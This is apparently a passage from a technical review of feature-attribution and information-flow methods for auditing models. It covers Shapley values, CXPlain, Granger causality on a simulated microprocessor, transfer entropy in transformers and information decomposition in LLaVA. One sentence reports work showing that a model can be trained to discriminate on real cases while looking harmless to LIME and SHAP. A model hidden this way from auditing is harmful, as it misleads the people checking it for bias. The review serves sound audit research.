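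Occlusion can be biased even if the masked part is independent of the rest, although they say it is unbiased in that case. In their own running example, the output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, and a removed input becomes 0. Removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, but each Shapley value is 1/2. These values don't depend on the distribution of the inputs, so making the inputs independent would not change them.

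### A change in error is not a change in output

Schwab and Karlen limit their causal claim to the model, because masking intervenes only on the model. CXPlain's scores measure how much an input improved the model's predictions. They do not measure whether the input causes the outcome in the real world. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that CXPlain is causal only in the sense that every other removal method is.

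Unlike many of those methods, CXPlain measures the effect on error, which also depends on the correct answer. Take the copying model from the first section, which outputs A's bit with probability 0.9 and ignores an independent bit B. Suppose the correct answer is always B's bit, and the auditor masks A with 0. In the half of runs where A was 1, the probability of outputting 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1. This raises the error by 2.197 nats when the correct answer is 1 and lowers it by the same amount when the correct answer is 0. A's average score is therefore zero, although A is the only input that affects the output.

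An error-based score suits a developer who wants to know which sensor a model's accuracy depends on. An auditor who wants to know what drives the output should measure the change in output directly. Prediction Difference Analysis, for example, uses the change in log odds:

aᵢ = log odds of f(X) − log odds of f(X without i)

Another option is to compute the same loss against the model's output on the full input, which works even when nobody knows the correct answer. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers two methods that do this, L2X and REAL-X.

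CXPlain removes one input at a time, so its computation grows linearly with the number of inputs, unlike that of Shapley values. Schwab and colleagues credit this to measuring error instead of output. But occlusion also removes one input at a time and measures output, while LossSHAP calculates Shapley values from the same kind of loss as CXPlain. SAGE also uses Shapley values of a loss, averaged over a whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey count SAGE as a boundary case because their taxonomy covers explanations of single predictions.

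### What should replace a removed input

The choice of mask can determine the score. In the model that responds to either input, masking with 0 gives both inputs a score of 0 on every run. If the mask is 1 instead, each input scores 2.197 nats whenever both bits are 0. Researchers who test vision-language models with null inputs, such as a blank image, must make the same choice.

Schwab and Karlen suggest that it might be more principled to take the masked input's distribution into account, and cite the paper that introduced causal strength. One can then draw many replacements and average the results, but there are two ways to draw them. If S is the set of inputs to keep and R the set to remove, the average output is one of these:

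observational: E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The observational version replaces the removed inputs with values that normally occur alongside the kept ones. The interventional version draws replacements from their overall distribution, regardless of the kept values. This breaks the link between kept and removed inputs, as shuffling photographs among questions does.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, was defined with the observational version but used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional version. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the program. The features may influence one another, but the program's output depends only on the numbers.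 Setting some of those numbers leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the interventional average equals E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. One can calculate it without knowing how the features are related in the world.

Their example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two inputs are always the same fair bit. The first row of the table gives the Shapley values of both inputs when x₁ = x₂ = 1. The second row gives them after adding a term to the model that is always zero on real data.

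| Model | Observational x₁ | Observational x₂ | Interventional x₁ | Interventional x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50.5 | −50 |

In the first row, the observational version gives half the credit to an input that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings, and found smaller errors with the interventional one. But they defined the correct score as an input's coefficient times its difference from its average, which is what the interventional version gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions can differ, but don't establish which is right.

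The second row illustrates the main objection to the interventional version, which is that it includes mismatched inputs that never occur. On real data this model always outputs 0 or 1, yet those inputs lead to scores of 50.5 and −50. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection and warned of implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. Frye and colleagues proposed using only realistic combinations of inputs.

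Unrealistic inputs can also hide a model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can train a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, which makes the resulting explanations look harmless.

Despite these two problems, the observational version is still not a measure of influence, because it gives credit to an input the model ignores. The interventional version is the right one for finding out what would happen if somebody changed an input. For that purpose, the large scores in the second row correctly show what a faulty sensor could do, but they are a poor summary of how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing replacements that might plausibly occur, such as photographs from other questions of the same type, though the result then describes only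 the effect of those replacements.

Some researchers want scores to include how features influence one another in the world. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, consider a feature X₁ that affects the output both directly and through X₂. The interventional version misses the indirect effect. The observational version credits X₂ with something it did not cause, because learning X₂ changes what one expects of X₁. Their method intervenes on individual links in a causal graph of the features, which the analyst must supply. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also requires causal knowledge, on the grounds that observational scores can mislead scientists even with only two features.

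For a model that reads a photograph and a question, such methods could estimate what would happen if the user had taken a different photograph, which might also have changed the question. Swapping the photograph while keeping the question fixed measures only the photograph's effect for that question, but the auditor can do it without knowing how users choose their questions.

### Features that are not the model's inputs

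Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, object that CXPlain's measure describes the effect of an intervention only if the auditor has measured every relevant variable. The objection is weak when the auditor masks the model's actual inputs, since the software receives all of them. It matters more when the auditor wants an explanation in terms of features such as "has a curved beak", which the model receives only as patterns of pixels.

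In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles, and trained a network to predict a response that depended only on vertical bars and circles. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the network's output. They then left circles out of their list of features, which hid the reason for this association. A score based on association would have made rectangles look important.

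They instead used FCI, an algorithm that runs many conditional independence tests to find which causal graphs fit the data, allowing for unmeasured causes. Consistent with the rule that generated the responses, FCI indicated that rectangles and the output shared an unmeasured cause, and that vertical bars were a possible cause of the output. The network predicted the responses with 81% accuracy, so it could have learned to use rectangles as a clue. Adding rectangles to test images, or erasing them, would show whether it had.

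The same method identified wing shape and wing pattern as the most stable causes of a bird classifier's output, and three lung findings as causes of a pneumonia classifier's output. Sani and colleagues judged these results plausible but said they had no expertise in birds or lungs. They also found that LIME and SHAP could highlight a wing without showing whether its shape or its pattern mattered. Masking squares of an image has the same limitation, because a mask over the wing removes both shape and pattern.

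## Checks inside a microprocessor and small neural networks

Masking an input shows whether the output depends on it, but not which route its influence takes through the system. An auditor with access to the system's internals can look for that route by recording the activity of its parts and scoring how well one part's activity predicts another's. In a few systems, researchers have compared these scores with the known wiring or with the effect of cutting a connection.

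### Granger causality in a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a computer chip whose workings engineers already understand. A nearly identical version powered the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a simulation could reproduce the state of every one. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall with nobody playing, so the chip only started the games up.

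To imitate recordings from brain regions, they added up the switching of transistors around five places on the chip and smoothed the totals over time. Two were in the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The other three were the status bits, the registers (which hold numbers in use) and the accumulator (which receives the results of arithmetic). For each game, they ran conditional Granger tests on 100 one-millisecond recordings, with 20 steps of history.

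The tests found links from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator, and both are real. They also found a link from the decoder to the registers, which fits the chip's design because the decoder's signals switch the registers on and off. But in Donkey Kong they found a link between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In Pitfall they found no link from the accumulator to the registers, although the accumulator does affect them. Five regions allow 20 directed links per game. Jonas and Kording give no overall error rate, so the results show that the tests can report false links and miss real ones, but not how often.

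They explain the errors by saying that the step from prediction to causal interaction is "tentative at best", but they do not trace either error to a particular cause. The false link may come from a shared source, since instructions drive the whole decoder and the five recordings do not include them.

The link may be missing because the recordings show how much switching takes place in a region but not which values it holds, so they may miss a transfer that involves little switching. Or the code that starts Pitfall may rarely move anything from the accumulator to the registers. Wiring shows what one region can do to another, which may differ from what it did in a particular run.

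Jonas and Kording also intervened on the chip, but on single transistors instead of regions. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Those 186 perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter for starting only one of the games, so calling some of them Donkey Kong transistors would be misleading. The intervention correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors do. Jonas and Kording did not cut links between regions, so the only check on the Granger results is the chip's known design.

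### Tracking information about a chosen message

Even a correct Granger link does not show what information the influence carries. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) cite their earlier finding that in some networks with feedback, the stronger Granger influence can run opposite to the message. They therefore first choose a variable M as the message, then look for the parts of the system that carry information about it.

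Measuring the mutual information between the message M and each part separately can miss the message. If M and W are independent fair bits, and two parts carry W and M ⊕ W, neither part alone gives information about M, so the message seems to vanish at this step and reappear when a later part combines the two. Under their definition, a part has M-information flow if it gives information about M when some set of other parts at the same step is known. They can then always follow the message along an unbroken path from input to output.

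Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, turned the definition into a score for neural networks. For a neuron V, it is

F(V) = max I(M ; V | S)

where the maximum is over all sets S of other neurons in the same layer, including the empty set. In the example above, both neurons score 1 bit, although one of them contains only noise. Two neurons that each copy M also score 1 bit each, because S can be empty, so redundancy does not reduce their scores as it would with a fixed condition. The number of sets doubles with every neuron added to the layer. A layer of three neurons requires four sets per neuron, and a layer of 100 would require about 6 × 10²⁹.

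A neuron sends the same value along all its outgoing connections, and each connection multiplies that value by its own weight. To compare these connections, Venkatesh and colleagues multiplied the neuron's flow by the absolute value of each connection's weight, which they describe as a heuristic.

### From classifier accuracy to bits

To estimate these flows, they trained classifiers to guess a binary message from the values of one or more neurons, then measured the accuracy a on new data. If the message is equally often 0 and 1, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information those values X contain:

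I(M ; X) ≥ 1 − H(a) bits

Here H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. An accuracy of 50% gives 0 bits, 80% gives 0.278 and 90% gives 0.531. If V and S together allow an accuracy of 90% and S alone allows 80%, the estimated conditional information for V given S is 0.531 − 0.278 = 0.253 bits.

The bound can be far too low even with the best possible classifier. Suppose a neuron reveals the message in 20% of cases and gives no clue in the rest. The neuron carries 0.2 bits about the message, but no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy, which gives a bound of only 0.029 bits. As with some of the neural estimators, the difference between two lower bounds is also not a bound.

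Errors can also push the score upwards. Venkatesh and colleagues replaced negative differences with zero and then took the largest value over all sets, so a neuron that carries no information about the message will tend to have a positive score when the estimates are noisy.

### Comparing flows with the effect of cuts

The experiments used two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as a person's sex. Venkatesh and colleagues call the label's flow accuracy flow and the attribute's flow bias flow. They call a network's output biased if it gives information about the protected attribute.

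Venkatesh and colleagues began with synthetic data in which the label and the protected attribute were independent. Two of the three input features gave information about the label for only one of the two groups, while the third was equally informative for both. They trained a network with one hidden layer of three neurons 100 times from different random starting weights, using 5,000 examples for training and another 5,000 to measure flows and effects.

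They repeated the experiment on 1994 US census records. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. They selected 10,600 records so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones. One network had the same layout as before, and a larger one had five inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

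The last network had five hidden layers of six neurons and had to separate handwritten 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s in the MNIST dataset. The protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even, and the training data contained twice as many 9s as 4s and twice as many 8s as 5s.

In each network, they cut one connection at a time by setting its weight to zero, measured the change in the output's accuracy and bias, and then restored the weight. The table shows how these changes correlate with the flows on the connections. A negative value means that cutting connections with larger flows tended to reduce accuracy or bias more.

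| Network | Connections leaving | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Inputs | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| Synthetic data | Hidden layer | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census, smaller | Inputs | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Census, smaller | Hidden layer | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, larger | Inputs | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Census, larger | First hidden layer | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| Census, larger | Second hidden layer | −0.04 | −0.10 |
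| Digits | Hidden layers 1 to 3 | −0.19 to −0.11 | −0.09 to −0.04 |
| Digits | Hidden layers 4 and 5 | −0.02 and 0.03 | 0.03 and 0.12 |

Flows predicted effects fairly well near the inputs of the census networks, but the scatter was wide. The strongest correlation, −0.77, leaves about 40% of the variation in the effects unexplained, and a correlation of −0.35 leaves 88%. These correlations were calculated across connections pooled from 100 networks, whereas an auditor usually has to rank the connections within one network.

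In the last layer, the link was weak everywhere. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the two output neurons providing the same information, so that cutting one connection affects only one of them.

For the digit network, they suggest that no single connection matters much in a network of that size. The estimates may also have been poor. They came from a faster method that assumes Gaussian variables and that had given erratic results on the synthetic data, where the relationships are nonlinear.

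In the smaller networks, part of the agreement between the scores and the effects of cutting connections may come from the weights. A connection's score includes the size of its weight, and cutting a connection with a large weight tends to change the output more, whatever information it carries. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test how well the weights alone would predict the effects.

Their second set of experiments is less open to this objection. They ranked neurons by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, which contains no weights, and gradually weakened all outgoing connections from the top-ranked neurons. They also ranked individual connections by the same ratio multiplied by the connection's weight. On the synthetic data, both methods reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2 points. When they reversed the ratio, bias rose and accuracy eventually fell.

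On the census data, weakening whole neurons worked better than weakening the same number of separately chosen connections. In the smaller census network, choosing neurons or connections at random gave results between those of the two ratios, so the ranking did better than chance. Weakening enough neurons or connections together produced similar trends in the digit network, even though flows barely predicted the effect of single cuts.

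### Full neurons without influence and empty ones with it

Venkatesh and colleagues chose experiments because they knew that no general guarantee was possible. They give two counterexamples. In the first, a neuron carries a lot of information about the protected attribute, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its flow is therefore large, even though removing it changes nothing. Multiplying the flow by the weights fixes this case, because every outgoing connection then scores zero. In the second, the neuron sends its information to another neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, and multiplying by the weights does not help.

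The second counterexample is a gate. Let the message M be a fair bit, and let an independent variable W be either 0 or −2 with equal probability. M and W each have their own neuron. A neuron in the next layer adds the two values and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2.

The neuron that carries W has zero flow, because W gives no information about M, whether or not the value of the other neuron is known. But W controls whether M reaches the output. The output contains 0.311 bits about M in the intact network, and the full 1 bit when the W neuron is removed, which has the same effect as fixing W at 0. An auditor who searches only for parts that contain information about a photograph could miss a gate like this, even though it affects how the model uses the photograph.

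### Transfer entropy between parts of a transformer

Unlike M-information flow, which compares the parts of one layer, transfer entropy needs a time series, so anyone who applies it inside a network has to decide what counts as time. In the doctoral dissertation *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (University of Central Florida, 2025), Barham proposes using it to map information flows between the components of a transformer. Barham also responds to criticisms of transfer entropy. A well-known example of such criticism is James and colleagues' objection to calling it a flow. The dissertation's abstract doesn't mention checking the results by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes.

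In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) treated successive training examples as time steps in small networks that were not transformers. They reduced each neuron's activity to 0 or 1 and found that transfer entropy between neighbouring layers fell during training. They report no ablations and warn that transfer entropy is not a definitive test of causality.

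It is also unclear what their score measures. As written, their formula tests whether one layer's response to an example helps predict the next layer's response to the following example. But a layer passes on its response to the current example immediately, and the examples came in random order. One example can therefore affect the response to the next only through the small change that training makes to the weights.

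### Generated tokens as time steps

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so each of its components produces a series with one value per token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, note that transformers allow several interpretations of time, and treated each generated token as one time step. They studied attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and recorded the length of each head's output vector while models wrote answers of 100 tokens.

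They extended partial information decomposition to pairs of attention heads at successive tokens, rather than calculating transfer entropy, and measured how much information was synergistic at both steps and how much was redundant at both. They then averaged over all of each head's pairs to rank the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. Heads in the middle layers tended to be synergistic, and those in early and late layers redundant. In a model with copies saved at different stages of training, this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually.

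Ablation supported the ranking. Removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score and found the same order in Google's Gemma 3 model, where removing synergistic heads reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing redundant heads reduced it least.

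These results show that a score from recorded activity can help find heads that matter. They are weaker evidence that these heads matter because of their synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues drew their random heads from the whole model, while the synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle, so the comparison does not separate the effect of synergy from that of position. They also used Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy, which can overstate redundancy.

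The tests also check a rank for each head, not a score for each link. Zhang and colleagues did cut links between whole layers, by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer. This leaves the other routes intact, as does attention knockout in a vision-language model, which blocks attention from some tokens to others.

When tokens are used as time steps, transfer entropy also misses influence that occurs within a single step. An attention head in an early layer can affect one in a later layer while the model is processing the same token, but transfer entropy uses only the early head's values from previous tokens. Directed information would include this influence.

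### Layers as time steps

Counting layers instead of tokens puts the early head before the late one. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, part of an online framework for checking explanations of neural networks, gives this formula for the transfer from a component X in layer l to a component Y in a later layer m:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₘ | Yₘ₋₁) − H(Yₘ | Yₘ₋₁, Xₗ)

The model runs each layer only once per token, and different layers do different things, so pooling values across layers makes little sense. The analyst has to run many inputs and compare the same pair of layers each time, as Wibral and colleagues recommend for processes that change over time.

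Yₘ₋₁ is harder to define, because an attention head exists in only one layer and has no earlier state of its own. One candidate is the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds its results to and later layers read from, but the complete stream just before a head determines the head's output exactly. If it is used as the past, X adds no further information and scores zero, however strongly Y depends on X. The alternating input scored zero for a similar reason.

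Conditioning on only part of the residual stream can make a common cause look like influence between heads. Suppose the prompt contains a fair random bit. An early head X copies it, and a late head Y also copies it directly from the residual stream, without using X's output. If the value chosen as Y's past does not contain the bit, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, yet removing X would leave Y unchanged. Transfer entropy gives the wrong answer here, although Mechanistic Validity's guide suggests that it can identify which of two heads informs the other when both read from the same place. Finding less transfer from Y to X would not show that X informs Y, since a late layer cannot affect an earlier one while processing the same token.

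### A score that already includes an ablation

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, use the name transfer entropy for a score that requires ablation. They wanted to shrink an image classifier by removing any of its 12 attention layers that it didn't need. Their score is the entropy of the output layer in the intact network minus its entropy when they bypass one or more attention layers. They calculate entropy from the spread of the layer's values, assuming a Gaussian distribution.

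Unlike Schreiber's measure, this one uses an intervention and does not condition on the output's past. It can also miss large effects, because the score would be zero if bypassing a layer scrambled the output but left the spread of every value unchanged.

It was still useful for choosing which layers to remove. Lin and colleagues picked the layers with the lowest combined score and gradually phased them out while retraining the network. They removed five of the 12 without reducing the accuracy of 81.8%. Removing six lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when they chose six at random.

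The score can rank layers differently from the immediate loss of accuracy. The supplement to *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* compares two sets of five layers that differ in only one layer. Before retraining, accuracy was 70.5% with the first set bypassed and 67.3% with the second, which makes the first look safer to remove. But the score favored removing the second set, which scored 81 against 446 for the first, and after retraining the second did better, with 81.8% accuracy against 81.2%. In this one comparison, the score better predicted which layers the network could learn to do without. The accuracy before retraining is more relevant to an auditor, because it shows how much the original network relied on the bypassed layers.

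## Image and question in the layers of a vision-language model

With access to a model's activations, the auditor can measure how well the photograph and the question predict the answer at each layer. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, two openly available models that join an image encoder to a language model. It found that most of the information about the answer at the last layer was in the activations for the question. The models may hardly use the photograph, but the way they process their input allows another explanation.

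LLaVA turns the photograph into a sequence of tokens, 576 of them in version 1.5, and puts the question's tokens after them. Every token has its own position in each of the 32 layers, and only attention moves information between positions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) points out that each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Information can therefore move from the image positions to the question positions, but not back.

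### From activations to four scores

Wu and colleagues used six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, and kept only examples that the models answered correctly. They had at least 900 per task and model. At each layer, they took four steps:

1. Average the activations over all image positions and, separately, over all question positions.
2. Compress each average with principal component analysis, keeping the directions that account for 95% of the variance.
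3. Make the result approximately Gaussian with a normalising flow, a neural network whose calculations can be reversed exactly.
4. Calculate mutual information from correlations, and split it by partial information decomposition into redundant, image-unique, language-unique and synergistic parts.

For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. Let I_V be the information from the image positions, I_L the information from the question positions, and I_VL the information from both together. The parts are then

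R = min(I_V, I_L)

U_V = I_V − R

U_L = I_L − R

S = I_VL − max(I_V, I_L)

Averaging over tokens hides more detail in the image than in the question. In LLaVA-1.5, each image token makes up only 1/576 of the average. Questions are much shorter, averaging 11.3 tokens in a set of six tasks with the same names, according to the supplement to *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). This difference in length alone could make the question positions look more informative.

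Principal component analysis keeps the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that predict the answer. Wu and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 components, as well as two other ways of summarising the positions. The same parts dominated each time, and the curves changed direction at similar layers.

A reversible flow preserves the mutual information between a source and a target if it transforms each separately. The main text of *How Vision Becomes Language* applies a flow to each source alone, but its appendix describes flows that take a source and the target together and make the pair standard Gaussian. Such a flow can remove the dependence between the two. For example, if x and y are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, replacing y with (y − 0.9x)/√0.19 is reversible, but it makes the variables independent and reduces their mutual information from 1.2 bits to 0. Zhao,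 Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, avoid this by training a separate flow for each source and for the target.

The redundancy rule compares amounts of information and ignores its content. It can therefore count independent information as redundant, as can Williams and Beer's original definition. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, call the rule poorly motivated, although it agrees with their preferred definition when all variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number.

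To check stability, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, resampled the data 1,000 times, and used separate examples to train the flows and to calculate the scores. They confirmed that no part was negative and that the parts added up to the total, which the formulas guarantee. They considered 900 examples enough, but reported no test with smaller samples, shuffled answers or simulated data with known scores.

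### The reported pattern

The table gives the last-layer results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in bits.

| Task | Redundant | Image-unique | Language-unique | Synergy | Language-unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 2.01 | 14.18 | 1.71 | 74.5% |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 5.31 | 15.40 | 3.54 | 48.1% |
| Choose a spatial relation | 0.13 | 0.50 | 18.83 | 0.65 | 93.6% |
| Compare two objects | 0.22 | 0.01 | 24.54 | 0.83 | 95.9% |
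| Yes-or-no logic | 0.07 | 0.58 | 12.62 | 0.35 | 92.7% |
| Locate an object | 0.03 | 0.00 | 22.70 | 0.59 | 97.3% |

Wu and colleagues report averages of about 82% for the language-unique part and 6% for the image-unique part. They also say that synergy stays below 2%, but in the table it is between 2.5% and 11.1% of the total in every task, and 5.7% of the average total.

Image-unique information peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Language-unique information typically dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. The curves for the two models were very similar, with average correlations of 0.98 for both language-unique information and redundancy, 0.96 for image-unique information and 0.93 for synergy. This agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the result is accurate, because the models share an image encoder and have closely related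 language models, and any bias in the method would affect both.

### More bits than the answers can hold

The scores are too large to be information about the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but the table's total for the yes-or-no task is 13.62 bits. Even if 1,000 examples all had different answers, each answer would carry only about 10 bits, and every total in the table is higher.

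Wu and colleagues also describe the target as the logit of the correct answer, which is the model's raw score for that answer. A logit is continuous, so the information about it has no such limit. But for the spatial-relation task, the total of 20.11 bits would mean that the averaged activations predict the logit with an error variance of less than a trillionth of the logit's variance, which is implausible after so much averaging and compression.

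The stated redundancy rule also cannot produce these results. Redundancy equals the smaller of I_V and I_L, so at least one unique part must be zero, yet both unique parts are positive in five of the six rows. This could happen if Wu and colleagues averaged some results where I_V was larger with others where I_L was larger, but they do not mention doing so.

They advise caution about the absolute number of bits and rely instead on which part is largest and how the parts change with depth. However, the 82% is a ratio of the same doubtful numbers.

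### Where information is and where it came from

Even perfect estimates would not show that language drives the answer. Suppose the photograph supplies a fair bit A, the question an independent fair bit B, and the answer is A ⊕ B. At first, the image position holds A and the question position holds B, so the decomposition gives 1 bit of synergy, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. An early layer then copies A to the question position and computes A ⊕ B there. The question position now determines the answer by itself, so the decomposition gives 1 bit of language-unique information and no synergy, even though changing the photograph's bit still flips the answer every time.

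Wu and colleagues interpret their curves similarly. They call the pattern "modal transduction", meaning that the model moves visual evidence into the question positions and finishes its reasoning there. But they also describe language-unique information as evidence available only from language. That description fits only before the first layer, when the question positions have not yet received anything from the image.

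The curves are weak evidence of such a transfer. The image activations at each layer depend only on those at the layer before, so their total information about the answer cannot increase with depth. One would expect a decline in any model with this layout, whether or not the content reaches the question positions.

The same reasoning applies to the two sets of positions together, because their activations at one layer determine those at the next. The steep late rise in language-unique information, which makes up most of the total in most tasks, therefore cannot be new information. The answer may be easier to read from the averaged activations in late layers, or the estimates may be wrong.

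Removing image tokens partway through the model gives more direct evidence. The supplement to *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that removing them from the last 20 layers of a 40-layer version of LLaVA left accuracy intact. Either the image information needed for the answers had already moved to other positions by then, or the answers did not depend on the image. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) likewise found that most visual information enters the instruction tokens in shallow layers.

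This happens at different depths for different tasks. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) reports that another model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, was most accurate on three general benchmarks when all image tokens were removed at layer 20. On two benchmarks that involve reading text in images, it was most accurate when they were removed around layer 27.

### Blocking attention from image to question

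Wu and colleagues tested their interpretation with an attention knockout that blocked the question positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image positions in all 32 layers. They predicted that image-unique information would rise because visual evidence would be trapped, synergy would rise because the model would need less efficient joint processing, and total information would rise to compensate. The table gives the changes at the last layer.

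| Task | Image-unique | Synergy | Total | Language-unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a spatial relation | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| Yes-or-no logic | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% | +3.8% |
| Locate an object | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% | +9.5% |
| Compare two objects | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Choose an attribute | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Choose a category | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |

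All three predictions held in only two of the six tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each task depends on vision and how much redundancy it has. Some of the changes are also tiny, such as the 86.3% fall, which is from 0.08 to 0.01 bits. For choosing a category, synergy fell by 0.13 bits, which is less than the 0.20-bit difference between the values that two tables in *How Vision Becomes Language* give for the unmodified model.

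A more basic problem is that the knockout cannot trap information in the image positions. These positions never receive information from the question positions, so their activations are identical with and without the knockout. If the target is the correct answer, I_V should stay the same, but for spatial relations it rose from 0.87 to 1.00 bits. If the target is the model's logit, the knockout changed the target, so the scores with and without it measure information about different targets.

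The language-unique results are even harder to reconcile with the transfer of visual evidence. After the knockout, the question positions contain nothing from the photograph, so if they had previously held image content that helped predict the correct answer, their information about that answer should have fallen. Instead, the language-unique part rose in three tasks and fell by at most 3.3% in the others. Wu and colleagues see the increases as compensation, but a model with fixed weights cannot recover details of a photograph at positions that no longer have access to it.

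Zhang and colleagues used a similar knockout, blocking attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from question to image in the earliest layers reduced this probability by about 60% on average across the six tasks. Blocking it around layer 10 reduced the probability by about 21% in four tasks, and by less in the other two. Most of the first drop came from blocking attention to patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and most of the second from blocking attention to the patches that contained those objects.

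They also blocked the last position, where the answer appears, from attending directly to the image. This had little effect in most tasks, but blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers reduced the answer's probability in all six. Together, these results are good evidence that image content influences the answer through the question positions, although some of the drop could come from the disruption itself.

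The supplement reports the same overall pattern for both models that Wu and colleagues studied. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the answer's probability fell by more than half on two tasks, comparing two objects and locating an object. Wu and colleagues found almost no change in total information for the comparison task and labelled the location task "pure language". One question in the location task is "In which part of the image is the dog?", which nobody can answer reliably without the image.

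### Two decompositions with different sources

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 models on multiple-choice questions. They used two sources, the image and text embeddings that enter the language model, before its layers mix them. To find out what each source predicts alone, they replaced the other with random noise that had a similar average and spread.

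By the end of training, synergy became the largest part in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the language-unique part became the largest in the 13B version. The layer-by-layer analysis used the same sources and converted each layer's activations into probabilities for the answer options. Synergy generally appeared in the middle-to-late layers and rose sharply at the last one.

In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) grouped a model's text, image and output embeddings into clusters and decomposed the information between them. Their contribution score for each input is its unique information divided by the sum of the unique information from both inputs. On GQA, the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B were 57.9% for text and 42.1% for the image. On another dataset, the unique information from each input stayed roughly constant across the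 model's layers.

| | Wu and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Activations at image and question positions | Image and text embeddings at the input | Clustered embeddings inside the model |
| Target | Correct answer or its logit | Model's probabilities for the options | Clustered output embeddings |
| Synergy in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Small | Largest part after training | Varies between layers |
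| Larger unique part in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language, by far | Language | Text, slightly |

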